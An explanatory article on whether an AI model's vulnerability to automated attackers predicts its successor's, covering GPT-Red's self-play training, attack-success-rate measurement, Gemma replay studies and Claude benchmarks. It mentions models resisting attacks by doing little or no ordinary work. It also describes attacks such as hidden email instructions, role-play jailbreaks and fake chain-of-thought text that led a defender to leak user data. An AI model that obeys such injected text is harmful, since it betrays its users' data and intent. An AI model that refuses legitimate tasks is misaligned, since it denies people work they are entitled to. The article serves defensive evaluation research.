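# Does an earlier AI model's vulnerability to an automated attacker predict weakness in its successor?

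## What does it mean to say that a model is highly vulnerable to an automated attacker?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, responds to text from the company that built the product, from the user, and from web pages, emails and files that the model opens during a task. Anyone who can put text in front of the model can try to change what it does. Developers attack their own models before release to find out how easily this can be done, and some now use automated attackers for part of this testing. These are AI systems or search programs that write attacks on a model, check the result and try again.

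Such tests concern a model that already exists, but developers and users also want to know about the next one. In July 2026, OpenAI's announcement *GPT‑Red* (2026) called the company's previous models "highly vulnerable" to the attacker of that name. The phrase can mean several things, and its meaning determines whether it is a warning about a successor, the later model that the same developer releases to replace an earlier one (its predecessor).

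### The attacks, and who makes them

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions it should ignore. Whether a model should ignore an instruction depends on the instruction's source. The research paper *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the ranking that OpenAI trains its models to respect. System messages come first, followed by developer messages, user messages, and text returned by tools such as web search.

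In a direct prompt injection, the user types the attack. Suppose a developer gives the model a secret PIN and forbids it to reveal any digit. A user carries out a direct injection by wording a request in a way that gets the model to reveal the PIN.

In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker's text sits in a web page, email or file, and the user may never see it. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, give the example of a user who asks an assistant to look through an inbox for urgent messages. One of the messages is a marketing email with a planted instruction to mark a certain email about a deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the user gets a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

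A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help its developer's policy forbids. The problem is the content of the answer, regardless of who asks for it. For example, a developer might bar its model from explaining how to cheat in exams, and a student might get the explanation anyway by asking for a short story in which the hero describes his method. Wallace and colleagues list this kind of fictional role-play as one method, along with rewording and indirection.

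Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. People can do it by hand. Dziemian and colleagues analysed a public competition, run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. Participants could read a model's reply and revise their attack before asking for a verdict.

An automated attacker works in much the same way, only faster. GPT-Red receives a goal and a place where it may put text, usually a single tool response or a few files. It writes an attack, sends it to the target model, reads what the target did and how a judge scored it, then edits the attack and sends it again. In one harmless exercise, the target had to keep a four-digit PIN secret, and GPT-Red found it by narrowing the possibilities step by step.

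In adversarial training, the developer trains the model on these attacks so that it learns to resist them. In the inbox example, the model would earn a reward for ignoring the planted instruction and still delivering the summary the user wanted. The reward has to depend on the summary too, because a model could otherwise resist every attack by doing nothing. In one test of indirect injection in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Nemotron 3 Ultra fell for only 4.6% of attacks, but this partly reflects inaction, since the model also completed only 21.7% of its ordinary tasks when no attack was present.

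### How testers build an attack success rate

The usual measure of vulnerability is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. Each ASR is specific to a scenario, a goal, a judge and a number of attempts.

In the Gray Swan competition, each scenario fixed the user's task, the place where the attacker's text would go and the harmful action the attacker wanted. Most scenarios used two judges. A program checked whether the model had carried out the action, and a language model scored the final reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether it concealed the manipulation. An attack counted as a success only if it passed both. An attempt was one interaction in which a participant tried to attack a model.

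The choice of judge can decide the result. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight jailbreak methods on three small open models, with 50 forbidden requests each. One method translated the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It succeeded in 96.0% of cases according to a judge that only looked for stock phrases of refusal, and in 2.7% according to a language model that checked how specific and convincing the answer was. When the researchers read one model's 50 final answers, they found that 31 were just the request translated back into English, so the model had neither refused nor helped.

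There are also two ways to count attempts. A tester can divide successes by attempts, which gives a rate per attempt, or find the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, which gives a rate per scenario. Researchers call both the "attack success rate". Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call the term misleading because it suggests a share of attacks, while in jailbreak studies it normally means a share of goals. Wallace and colleagues use it in one experiment for the share of test cases with at least one success and in another for an average over attempts. Reflection AI distinguishes the two and calls the rate per scenario the break rate.

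The success rate per attempt can differ greatly from the share of scenarios broken. In the competition, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, yet participants broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 8.5% of attempts and in all 37 scenarios. Gemini's rate was therefore 17 times Claude's per attempt, but less than three times Claude's per scenario. Reflection AI saw something similar when Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, made up to 200 attempts per scenario on Reflection's own model, Beam. In areas such as cyberattacks and indirect injection, few attempts succeeded, but Shade still broke most scenarios. Shade deliberately explores many approaches that fail, so its success rate per attempt understates what a persistent attacker can do.

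### From one attempt to many

If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and attempts are independent, the per-attempt success rate determines the share of scenarios the attacker breaks. The chance of at least one success in *K* attempts on a scenario is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. For example, if 4% of attempts succeed and the attacker gets 15 attempts per scenario, all 15 fail with probability 0.96^15, or about 54%, so the attacker breaks about 46% of scenarios.

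That holds only if every scenario is equally weak. Suppose instead that 4 scenarios in 100 always fail and the other 96 never do. The rate per attempt is again 4%, but 15 attempts, or even 15,000, would break only those 4 scenarios. Mixed cases fall between these two extremes.

| How weakness is spread over 100 scenarios | Rate per attempt | Broken within 15 attempts | Broken within 200 attempts |
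|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 fail 4% of the time | 4% | 46% | nearly 100% |
| 20 fail 20% of the time, 80 never | 4% | 19% | 20% |
| 4 always fail, 96 never | 4% | 4% | 4% |

The average is the same in every row, so it doesn't show which row describes a given model. A developer who reports "4%" may have a model that almost any patient attacker can break almost anywhere, or one that has a few weak spots and resists attacks everywhere else. These two cases need different fixes and presumably support different forecasts about the next model.

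Real models seem to fall between the extremes. The 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 average roughly 324 per scenario. If every attempt had a 0.5% chance of success in every scenario, that many attempts would have broken about 30 of the 37 scenarios, but participants broke 13. Participants chose their own scenarios, so uneven effort may explain part of the gap, but some scenarios were probably much harder than others.

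Chouldechova and colleagues found that success can spread to more requests while the average success rate barely changes. They put 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 chat models and drew 49 answers per request under each of many settings that control how random the answers are. The success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% at all but the most random settings, but the share of requests with at least one success among the 49 answers rose as the settings grew more random. More requests had moved from practically no chance of success to a small one, and a small chance adds up over 49 tries. Nguyen and colleagues found a more extreme case with Llama 2. By their stricter judge's standard, none of 50 plainly worded requests succeeded when the model answered each one once, and half succeeded when it answered each one 100 times.

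A tester who records the results for each scenario can extrapolate to larger numbers of attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the chances of success for individual requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The share of requests still unbroken after *N* attempts then shrinks roughly in proportion to *N*^(−α), where α depends on how many requests have a chance close to zero. If α is 0.4, a tenfold increase in attempts leaves about 40% of the unbroken requests still unbroken. If half of all requests were unbroken after 100 attempts, about a fifth would be unbroken after 1,000. Using 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the attack success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error below 2 percentage points,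 compared with 12 for a simple baseline.

The ranking of two attack methods can also change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a method that makes small random changes to the text did worse than a rival on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. The fitted curve applies to one combination of attacker, model, judge and set of requests, so it doesn't justify extrapolating to a successor, which is a different model.

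Attackers like GPT-Red learn from each reply, so their attempts are not independent and neither the simple formula nor the fitted curve strictly applies. Wallace and colleagues compared an attacker that made separate attempts with the same attacker making attempts in sequence and reading the results. With the same number of queries, the sequential version broke more test cases, and its lead grew as the number of queries increased.

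A high attack success rate therefore depends on the attacker, the budget and the judge as well as the model. Kaur argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) that changing the attack method or the scoring rule changes the rate even when the model stays the same.

### Three predictions about the successor

The claim that a predecessor's vulnerability predicts weakness in its successor can involve up to three predictions, and one could be true of a successor while another is false.

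One way a successor can be weak is that old attacks still work on it. Testers can check this by replaying attacks that succeeded on the predecessor, unchanged, against the successor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes such a test, which uses a fixed set of jailbreak prompts that GPT-Red and other attackers wrote to break earlier GPT models. Replay is easy to run and repeat, but it covers only attacks that somebody has already found.

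A bolder prediction is that the same attacker will succeed in a new search, where it can adapt to the successor and look for weaknesses that the predecessor never had. Wallace and colleagues ran this kind of test when they used GPT-Red to attack each OpenAI model from GPT-5.3 onward.

Someone worried about real attacks mostly wants to predict whether a new attacker will succeed. A new attacker is a person or program that nobody has used to train or test the successor. OpenAI approximated this for GPT-6 Astra with attackers it had held out of the model's training. These attackers converse over several turns and adjust to the model's answers.

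If replaying the old attacks against the successor succeeds, a fresh search by the same attacker should succeed too, since it can begin with those attacks. But a successor may resist every old attack and still be vulnerable to a new one from the same attacker. Even if it withstands the fresh search, it may have weaknesses that only an attacker with different methods would find.

Each prediction should also specify a success rate and an attack budget, or it comes true too easily. Participants in the Gray Swan competition broke all 13 models at least once, as *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also reports. The prediction that some attack will work on the successor would therefore probably be true of almost any model, and knowing the predecessor's record adds little to it.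 A prediction that could fail would be that an attacker that broke 80 of 100 scenarios on the predecessor, with 15 attempts at each, will break about as many on the successor with the same budget and the same judge.

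## What did GPT-Red show about OpenAI's earlier models and about GPT-5.6?

OpenAI's work with GPT-Red comes close to testing whether an earlier model's vulnerability predicts weakness in its successor, because OpenAI could use the same attacker on a series of successive GPT-5 models. In July 2026 it released GPT-5.6 in three versions: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, but had trained the older models against only weaker automated attackers, or none.

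### How GPT-Red learned to attack

Long before GPT-Red, developers trained models on attacks written by people or language models, or taken from incidents in real products. Wallace and colleagues argue that these collections are too small, so a model soon learns to resist the patterns they contain but stays vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. They wanted an attacker that would keep finding new attacks as its targets improved.

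They built it through self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which the attacker and the models it attacks (the defenders) train at the same time. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a score, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Each round of GPT-Red's self-play had the same steps:

1. The training system picks a task, such as answering a question from a company's files, and a defender to carry it out.
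2. It picks the place where the attacker may write, typically the result of one tool call, and sets a goal, such as getting the defender to send a secret key to an outside address. The attacker also receives some context, for instance the user's latest message.
3. After trying out and revising attacks on the defender, the attacker submits one final version. The trial runs don't count.
4. Programs and language models check that the attack keeps to the rules. If it doesn't, the attacker scores zero.
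5. The system inserts the final attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
6. The attacker earns a reward if the attack reaches its goal. The defender earns one for resisting and for completing the user's task.
7. Both models update on their scores.

The check in step 4 is there because an attacker trained for reward will cheat if cheating earns more reward. It might, for example, rewrite a part of the task that no outsider could reach. Wallace and colleagues let GPT-Red edit only one tool response or a few ordinary files, not privileged files such as the one in which a user leaves standing instructions for a coding agent. But after a trial, GPT-Red sometimes sees everything the defender did, and often how probable each piece of the defender's output was. Someone attacking a commercial product would usually see much less.

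Most of the tasks began as ordinary training tasks for OpenAI's models, such as browsing the web, handling email and calendars, calling software functions, and writing code. The range of attack scenarios can therefore grow as OpenAI trains its models to do more kinds of work. Other tasks cover jailbreaks, attacks hidden in images, and direct injections, where a program can check whether the defender kept its rule.

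In smaller experiments, Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker and a defender together. When the attacker found a strategy that worked, the defender learned to resist it, and the attacker's success rate dipped until it found another. Early attacks crudely told the defender to disregard its instructions, and later ones were more elaborate. Later versions of the attacker were better than earlier ones at breaking almost every version of the defender, so the attacker was gaining general skill. When the researchers trained only the attacker, it did well mainly against the defender it had trained on.

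The researchers compared defenders trained against three kinds of attacker: a fixed language model, the same kind of model that could also query its target, and an attacker that learned during training. Defenders trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust.

An attacker that trains against a single defender tends to settle on one narrow kind of attack. Wallace and colleagues saw this in early runs, so they added many defenders, including some that were highly robust to different kinds of attack. The attacker then had to find each defender's weaknesses.

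OpenAI built GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained it against a range of past models up to and including GPT-5.5, but not against GPT-5.6. The training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning of a recent production model.

### What GPT-Red found in the older models

OpenAI tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 in an internal copy of the Gray Swan competition. It removed the human attacks from the scenarios, which GPT-Red had not trained on, and had GPT-Red write new attacks. According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

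These rates are shares of scenarios, so at 84% GPT-5.1 was weak across most of the test, and OpenAI could not have fixed it by patching a few weak spots. However, the setting favoured the attacker. Dziemian and colleagues explain that attackers in the original competition saw the conversation so far and knew which action they had to trigger. A criminal who plants text in an email would have to guess much of that. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to a single planted message. But that bound accounts for attackers' knowledge and not their skill, and GPT-Red broke more than six times as many scenarios as people did.

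The comparison with people is less secure than the result for GPT-5.1. Between 130 and 160 people attacked most models in the competition, but they chose their own scenarios, so the human figure depends partly on where they put their effort. Wallace and colleagues also ran GPT-5.5 as an attacker without any special training. It roughly matched the human red-teamers when it wrote a single attack without querying the target. It did considerably better once it could query the target, and GPT-Red did better still. Part of GPT-Red's lead over people therefore came from trying and revising, which an ordinary model can also do with the right tools. The researchers add that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

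GPT-Red also succeeded against a newer target, a coding agent built on GPT-5.4 mini. It tried to make the agent leak data in ten scenarios, and could choose which to work on next and apply lessons from one to another. GPT-5.5, with the same tools but without GPT-Red's training, matched it on the easier scenarios and then stopped making progress, while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. GPT-Red also manipulated a live agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office.

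Wallace and colleagues report working attacks against every earlier model in the GPT-5 series. According to the announcement, GPT-Red could break "nearly all" the models it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* describes a chart in which GPT-Red's success rate falls steadily from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6 Sol.

Wallace and colleagues also replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training run on GPT models that it had not trained against, including earlier ones up to GPT-5.2. The attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on the earlier GPT-5 models. This suggests that successive models share weaknesses, but the test only shows that attacks from a run that included newer and tougher targets also work on older ones. A developer about to release a model needs to know whether attacks on the old model will work on the new one, which is less likely if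 each generation is more robust than the last.

Another experiment suggests that models share only some of their weaknesses. An early version of GPT-Red trained against nine defenders that stayed fixed, and the researchers tried the attacks it found on each defender against the other eight. Many did not transfer well because GPT-Red had tailored them to a particular defender. If a predecessor is vulnerable mostly to such tailored attacks, replaying them on its successor could make the successor look safe when the attacker has not yet looked for the successor's own weaknesses.

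Other attacks exploit a more general weakness. The main example is the fake chain of thought, which imitates the notes a reasoning model writes for itself before it answers. GPT-Red learned to write such text and plant it, for instance, in a search result. The defender then treated the planted text as its own earlier reasoning and acted on it. In one simulated case, the planted notes cited a company policy that did not exist, and the defender sent out user data to comply with it. Wallace and colleagues report that this style of attack works reliably against a wide range of models.

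According to MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026), human researchers with no connection to OpenAI came up with a very similar attack at about the same time, while working on gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI maintains that GPT-Red found it first. For prediction, it matters more that two attackers found the same weakness separately and on different models. Such a weakness is a better candidate to appear in the next model than one that only GPT-Red could find, and on only one defender.

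### Why the older tests looked reassuring

Before GPT-Red, OpenAI's published tests suggested that prompt injection was becoming a minor problem. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company's report on the model's safety testing, includes two tests that use fixed sets of attacks. "Connectors" uses known attacks in text that reaches the model from connected services such as email. The other test uses stronger versions of these attacks, aimed at web search and function calls. The scores below show the share of attacks each model resisted.

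| Model | Connectors | Search and function calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | no score |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 91.0% |

GPT-5.2 resisted almost every attack in the Connectors test, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them. Yet GPT-Red broke GPT-5.5. The test had become saturated, meaning that scores were so close to the maximum that it could no longer distinguish robust models from vulnerable ones. Resisting a fixed set of attacks did not show that GPT-5.5 would resist an attacker who could write new ones. OpenAI dropped both tests from the GPT-6 Astra system card in September 2026 because recent models had saturated them.

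The test of search and function calls gave a better warning than the Connectors test. GPT-5.4 still fell for about 30% of the search and function-call attacks, even though its Connectors score was nearly perfect. Together, the two scores showed that the models remained vulnerable, but not how much more an attacker that learns would find.

OpenAI had also been training its models against earlier, weaker versions of GPT-Red. This practice began with GPT-5.2 according to Wallace and colleagues, and with GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. Either way, several of the models that GPT-Red broke had already trained on attacks from those earlier versions. Their resistance to the weaker versions did not protect them from the stronger one.

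GPT-5.1 had substantial robustness training, but none against strong automated attackers. It therefore had less protection than its immediate successors, so we can't assume that GPT-Red also broke 84% of scenarios on GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5.

### How GPT-5.6 held up

OpenAI included attacks written by GPT-Red in GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning, alongside the usual capabilities and safety training. To test whether GPT-5.6 had learned to resist prompt injection in general or only the attacks it had seen, Wallace and colleagues held several things back from training.

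One method was to split GPT-Red's attacks by strength, measured by how often each attack worked over several tries on a defender. The weaker half went into GPT-5.6's training, and the stronger half became the test. Suppose GPT-Red had written 1,000 attacks with a median success rate of 30%. GPT-5.6 would train on the 500 that worked less than 30% of the time and be tested on the other 500. This is harder than a random split, in which the training set would include many attacks as strong as those in the test. But both halves came from the same attacker, so a good score shows that resistance extends to stronger attacks from GPT-Red and is weaker evidence of resistance to other attackers.

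The researchers also held back one set of tasks from training in each main area, such as web search and function calling. They held back all coding-agent tasks, so GPT-5.6 faced attacks in that area without having trained on any.

GPT-5.6 resisted slightly more than 50% of the attacks on the hardest of these tests and 89% on the easiest. It did better than earlier OpenAI models on all of them. Scoring errors account for some of its failures, since they can prevent any model from reaching 100%. MIT Technology Review also reports that, for some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks, more than 90% worked on GPT-5, the first model in the series, and fewer than 23% worked on GPT-5.6.

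In the other main test, GPT-Red searched for new attacks on each model from GPT-5.3 onward in the internal copy of the Gray Swan scenarios, and could again try out attacks and revise them. On August 3, OpenAI added results of this kind to the GPT-5.6 system card. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the failure rates for indirect injections as 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. For direct injections, Sol failed on 0.05% of attacks.

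These figures are much lower than the share of strong attacks that got through because OpenAI divided successes by the number of times GPT-Red queried the defender, so the rate includes its early, exploratory attempts. The tests with strong attacks used only attacks that had already worked well on another model. GPT-5.6 can therefore resist 96% of GPT-Red's attempts but a much smaller share of its best ones.

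The 3.77% also can't be compared with the 84% for GPT-5.1, although both come from versions of the same competition. The 84% is a success rate per scenario, while the 3.77% is a rate per attempt, and the successful attempts could be spread across many scenarios or only a few. The Decoder points out that at a 3.77% rate, a sizable number of attacks would still succeed over hundreds or thousands of attempts.

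The largest improvement was on fake chain-of-thought attacks. Wallace and colleagues tested both models on examples from an attacker that had specialised in this method. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of them and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. Both models ran with a high level of reasoning, in the same kind of setup that OpenAI uses in its products. A forecast of GPT-5.6's resistance to these attacks based on GPT-5.1's would have been badly wrong, because OpenAI knew about the attacks and trained against them.

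GPT-5.6 also did well against attacks written by people. It resisted every attack in the set that Wallace and colleagues took from the 2025 competition; one apparent success turned out to be a scoring error. Because the test replayed old attacks, the result is little evidence of how the model would handle new ones. GPT-5.6 also did better than GPT-5.1 on Tensor Trust, a set of attacks from an online game in which players tried to get past each other's password protection.

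A model can resist attacks by doing less. OpenAI tested for this and reports that GPT-5.6's normal capabilities were unaffected and that its greater resistance did not come from refusing legitimate requests.

### How far the results reach

The fresh search is good evidence that GPT-5.6 is much harder for GPT-Red to attack than its predecessors were. GPT-Red could write new attacks for it, in scenarios that neither model was trained on, so GPT-5.6 could not have resisted them just by memorising old attacks. Doubts remain about other attackers, other kinds of attack and other versions of the model.

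GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, but GPT-Red had never trained against GPT-5.6, so GPT-5.6 had an advantage that it would not have against a new attacker. At least one test with different attacks showed almost no improvement over GPT-5.5. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 20.8% of the time against GPT-5.5, according to figures quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

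Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red has also had less practice with attacks that use images, attacks that unfold over several turns, and jailbreaks. In the system card's direct and indirect tests, the attacker controlled only one message, so GPT-Red's low success rates there don't cover attacks that build up to a request over a long exchange, which human attackers can carry out without much trouble.

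The system card includes a jailbreak test in which attackers converse with the model over several turns, adjusting to its answers to try to get harmful help. GPT-5.6 Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.5, in sharp contrast to the gains on prompt injection. OpenAI regards the jailbreak results as directional because it is still revising the test. GPT-5.5's performance would have been a good guide to GPT-5.6 Sol's on jailbreaks, where GPT-Red had trained less, but a poor one on prompt injection, where OpenAI had concentrated its training.

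OpenAI tested the models without the other safeguards it uses in its products, such as separate classifiers that look for unsafe output. Wallace and colleagues note that this makes the success rates higher than real attackers would achieve. Nobody outside the company can repeat the tests with the same attacker, because OpenAI has decided not to release GPT-Red.

The name GPT-5.6 also covers more than one set of models. On August 6, 2026, OpenAI put new versions of Sol and Luna into ChatGPT, while Codex, its coding agent, and ChatGPT Work kept the July versions. The prompt injection section of *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's system card for the August models, describes tests with known attacks but none with GPT-Red. The new models did about as well on those attacks as the previous ChatGPT models of the same type. OpenAI also ran the August safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting available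 in the product, whereas Wallace and colleagues had tested the July model at a high one. The 0.05% rate therefore applies to the July version of Sol, not the version introduced in ChatGPT in August.

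## How much of a weakness carries over from one model generation to the next?

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks and then tested it with GPT-Red, so the steep fall in GPT-Red's success is better evidence of what that training achieved than of how weaknesses usually pass from one model to the next. A better test would use the same attacker, starting from scratch each time, against several generations that had never trained on its attacks. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, did this with four generations of Google's Gemma models.

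### An evolutionary attacker against four Gemma models

Mitra attacked the models with MAP-Elites, an evolutionary search that sorts attacks into a grid by their features and stores only the best one in each cell. In each round, the program changes a stored attack and sends the new version to the target, and a language model judges the reply. The new attack replaces the one in its cell if it scores higher.

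The grid keeps the attacks varied. A search that kept only the highest scorers would soon fill up with versions of a single trick, much as happened in early runs when GPT-Red trained against one defender. The attacks stored at the end, called the archive, roughly show where a model is weak. Mitra's attacks were jailbreaks in seven categories of harm, including cybercrime and misinformation.

An attack counted as a success only if the judge found that the model had not refused and that its answer was harmful. Because the search makes random choices, its results can vary between runs against the same model, so Mitra ran it three times per model from different random starting points (seeds).

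The success rate per attack, averaged over the three seeds, was 21.3% for Gemma 1, 19.0% for Gemma 2, 33.7% for Gemma 3 and 12.3% for Gemma 4. The four models make three pairs of predecessor and successor.

| Pair | Predecessor's rate | Successor's rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 to Gemma 2 | 21.3% | 19.0% | −2.3 |
| Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 | 19.0% | 33.7% | +14.7 |
| Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 | 33.7% | 12.3% | −21.4 |

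Gemma 2 was about as vulnerable as its predecessor, but Gemma 3 was far more vulnerable than Gemma 2. Gemma 3 was the most vulnerable generation, almost three times as vulnerable as its successor, Gemma 4, which was the least vulnerable.

### How firm the Gemma figures are

Results from the three searches varied little on Gemma 3 (standard deviation 1.3 points) but widely on Gemma 2 (10.6 points). The small drop from Gemma 1 to Gemma 2 is therefore too uncertain to interpret, and Gemma 2 may not be weaker than Gemma 4. The Gemma 3 result is firmer because each of its three searches found a higher rate than any search of Gemma 2 or Gemma 4.

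Even so, Mitra does not claim statistical significance, because three seeds per model are too few to support it. There are 20 ways to divide six results into two groups of three, and only two of them put every result in one group above every result in the other. A test that compares ranks therefore cannot give a p-value below 2/20, or 0.10, however large the gap, and the usual threshold is 0.05. With four seeds per model, the minimum would have been 2/70, or about 0.03.

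More seeds would estimate each model's rate more precisely, but there would still be only three pairs of predecessor and successor, all from one developer. The models also range in size from 7 billion to 31 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so generation is not the only difference between them.

The judge is another source of error. Mitra had a larger language model check the answers that the first judge had labelled harmful, and it agreed with 74% of the labels. If it disagreed equally often for all four models, every rate drops by about a quarter and the order stays the same. Gemma 3 would fall below Gemma 4 only if the second judge had rejected almost two-thirds of Gemma 3's harmful labels and none of Gemma 4's.

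### What happened when Mitra replayed the attacks

Mitra also sent each generation's archive of attacks, unchanged, to the other three generations. The results form a four-by-four table called a replay matrix. The diagonal shows how each archive did on the model it came from, and the other twelve cells show how the archives did on the other models.

Few attacks carried over. In the twelve replays between generations, 1.4% to 7.9% of attacks drew a harmful answer. Gemma 4 was the most resistant, with 1.4% to 2.8% of attacks working, depending on which older model they came from.

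If Google had tested Gemma 3 before release by replaying the attacks from Gemma 2, at most 7.9% would have worked, compared with 19.0% on Gemma 2. Gemma 3 would have looked less than half as vulnerable as Gemma 2, but a new search found it almost 1.8 times as vulnerable. Replay would have correctly shown that Gemma 4 was less vulnerable than its predecessor, but it would have put the attack success rate at 2.8% or lower, when a new search found 12.3%.

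When OpenAI replayed GPT-Red's attacks on its earlier GPT-5 models, they carried over better than Mitra's did. But GPT-Red had trained against many models, while Mitra's search evolved each archive against only one.

### The correction to the study

The first version of Mitra's paper, from June 2026, reported much more transfer than the second, from November 2026. The first version counted an attack as successful whenever the model did not refuse. The second also requires a harmful answer, and it reports the old figures separately as the non-refusal rate.

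The two criteria differ because a model can reply without helping. When the student asks for a story whose hero explains how to cheat in exams, for example, the model might write one in which the hero cheats but never describes the method. That reply counted as a success for the attacker under the old criterion but counts as a failure under the new one. Nguyen and colleagues had a similar problem with translated requests, where a judge that only checked for refusals scored nearly every attempt as a success.

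When Mitra tested each archive on its own model, the old criterion gave rates two to three times as high as the new one, but on replayed attacks the rates were 6 to 16 times as high. The old criterion could therefore have scored a replay at 18% to 48% when only 3% of attacks drew harmful answers.

The gap is probably wider for replays because the search had refined each attack against one particular model. On that model, an attack that got past the refusal often got harmful content too. Another model might also reply, but the search had not refined the attack to get harmful content from that model.

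The correction doesn't change the ranking of the four generations, and Gemma 3 is still the most vulnerable. But it greatly changes how many attacks appear to carry over between generations. Under the old count, a large share of one generation's attacks seemed to work on the next. Most of them got a reply, but only a few got harmful help.

### Totals can hide a weakness that persisted

Large shifts between categories of harm aren't visible in the overall rates. Cybercrime was the weakest category in each of the first three generations, with attack success rates between 47% and 83%, but its rate fell to 2% in Gemma 4. The rate for misinformation rose from 17% in Gemma 2 to 80% in Gemma 3, then fell to 53% in Gemma 4.

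Gemma 4 had the lowest overall attack success rate of the four models, at 12.3%, but about half of the misinformation attacks on it still succeeded. If the seven categories counted equally, misinformation would account for about 7.5 of those 12.3 percentage points, and the other six categories would average under 6%.

Forecasts for single categories would not have been reliable either. A forecast made after Gemma 2 that cybercrime would stay the weakest category would have been right for Gemma 3, but the same forecast made after Gemma 3 would have failed completely for Gemma 4. Gemma 2's results showed little sign of the misinformation problem in Gemma 3, but Gemma 3's misinformation problem predicted Gemma 4's well.

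### Claude models under one outside test

Gemma's record went up and down. Anthropic's Claude models, tested against attacks of a different kind, have mostly improved. The company reports results on a benchmark from Gray Swan, the firm that ran the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. It measures how likely an attacker is to succeed with an indirect prompt injection within a given number of attempts. Schneier on Security and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* give these figures from mid-2026 for success within 15 attempts:

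| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so the 0.2-point gap between them gives a rough idea of which differences are small enough to ignore. The drop from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is much larger. On a single attempt, the rate fell from 0.5% to 0.2%.

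Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the next Opus release, reported in September 2026 that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the document. For this kind of attack, the previous Opus model's rate would therefore have matched or overestimated its successor's rate at both steps.

In the table, Anthropic's model was also more robust than OpenAI's in both generations. GPT-5.5 was nearly four times as likely to fall to an attacker as Opus 4.8, and GPT-5.6 Sol was ten times as likely as Opus 5. From the older models' rates, one could have predicted which company's next model would resist better, but those rates were a poor guide to the size of the gap. Muse Spark, the most robust model from any company other than Anthropic, had a rate of 16.5%.

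Anthropic's own tests had a similar result. According to Digital Applied (2026), which summarised the Fable 5 system card, an attacker that adapted to the model over 200 attempts per scenario in coding tasks succeeded about a fifth as often against Fable 5 as against Opus 4.8.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, in which very strong attacks against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt and 63% of the time within 100. The one-attempt rate is far above the 0.5% for Opus 4.8 on the later benchmark. But the two benchmarks may have used different attacks, in which case part of the drop would come from the change of test.

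### Where the remaining weakness lies

The vulnerability of Anthropic's models also depends on the kind of software they operate. VentureBeat describes tests of Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 in which all 200 attacks in a restricted coding environment failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6%. Anthropic's additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

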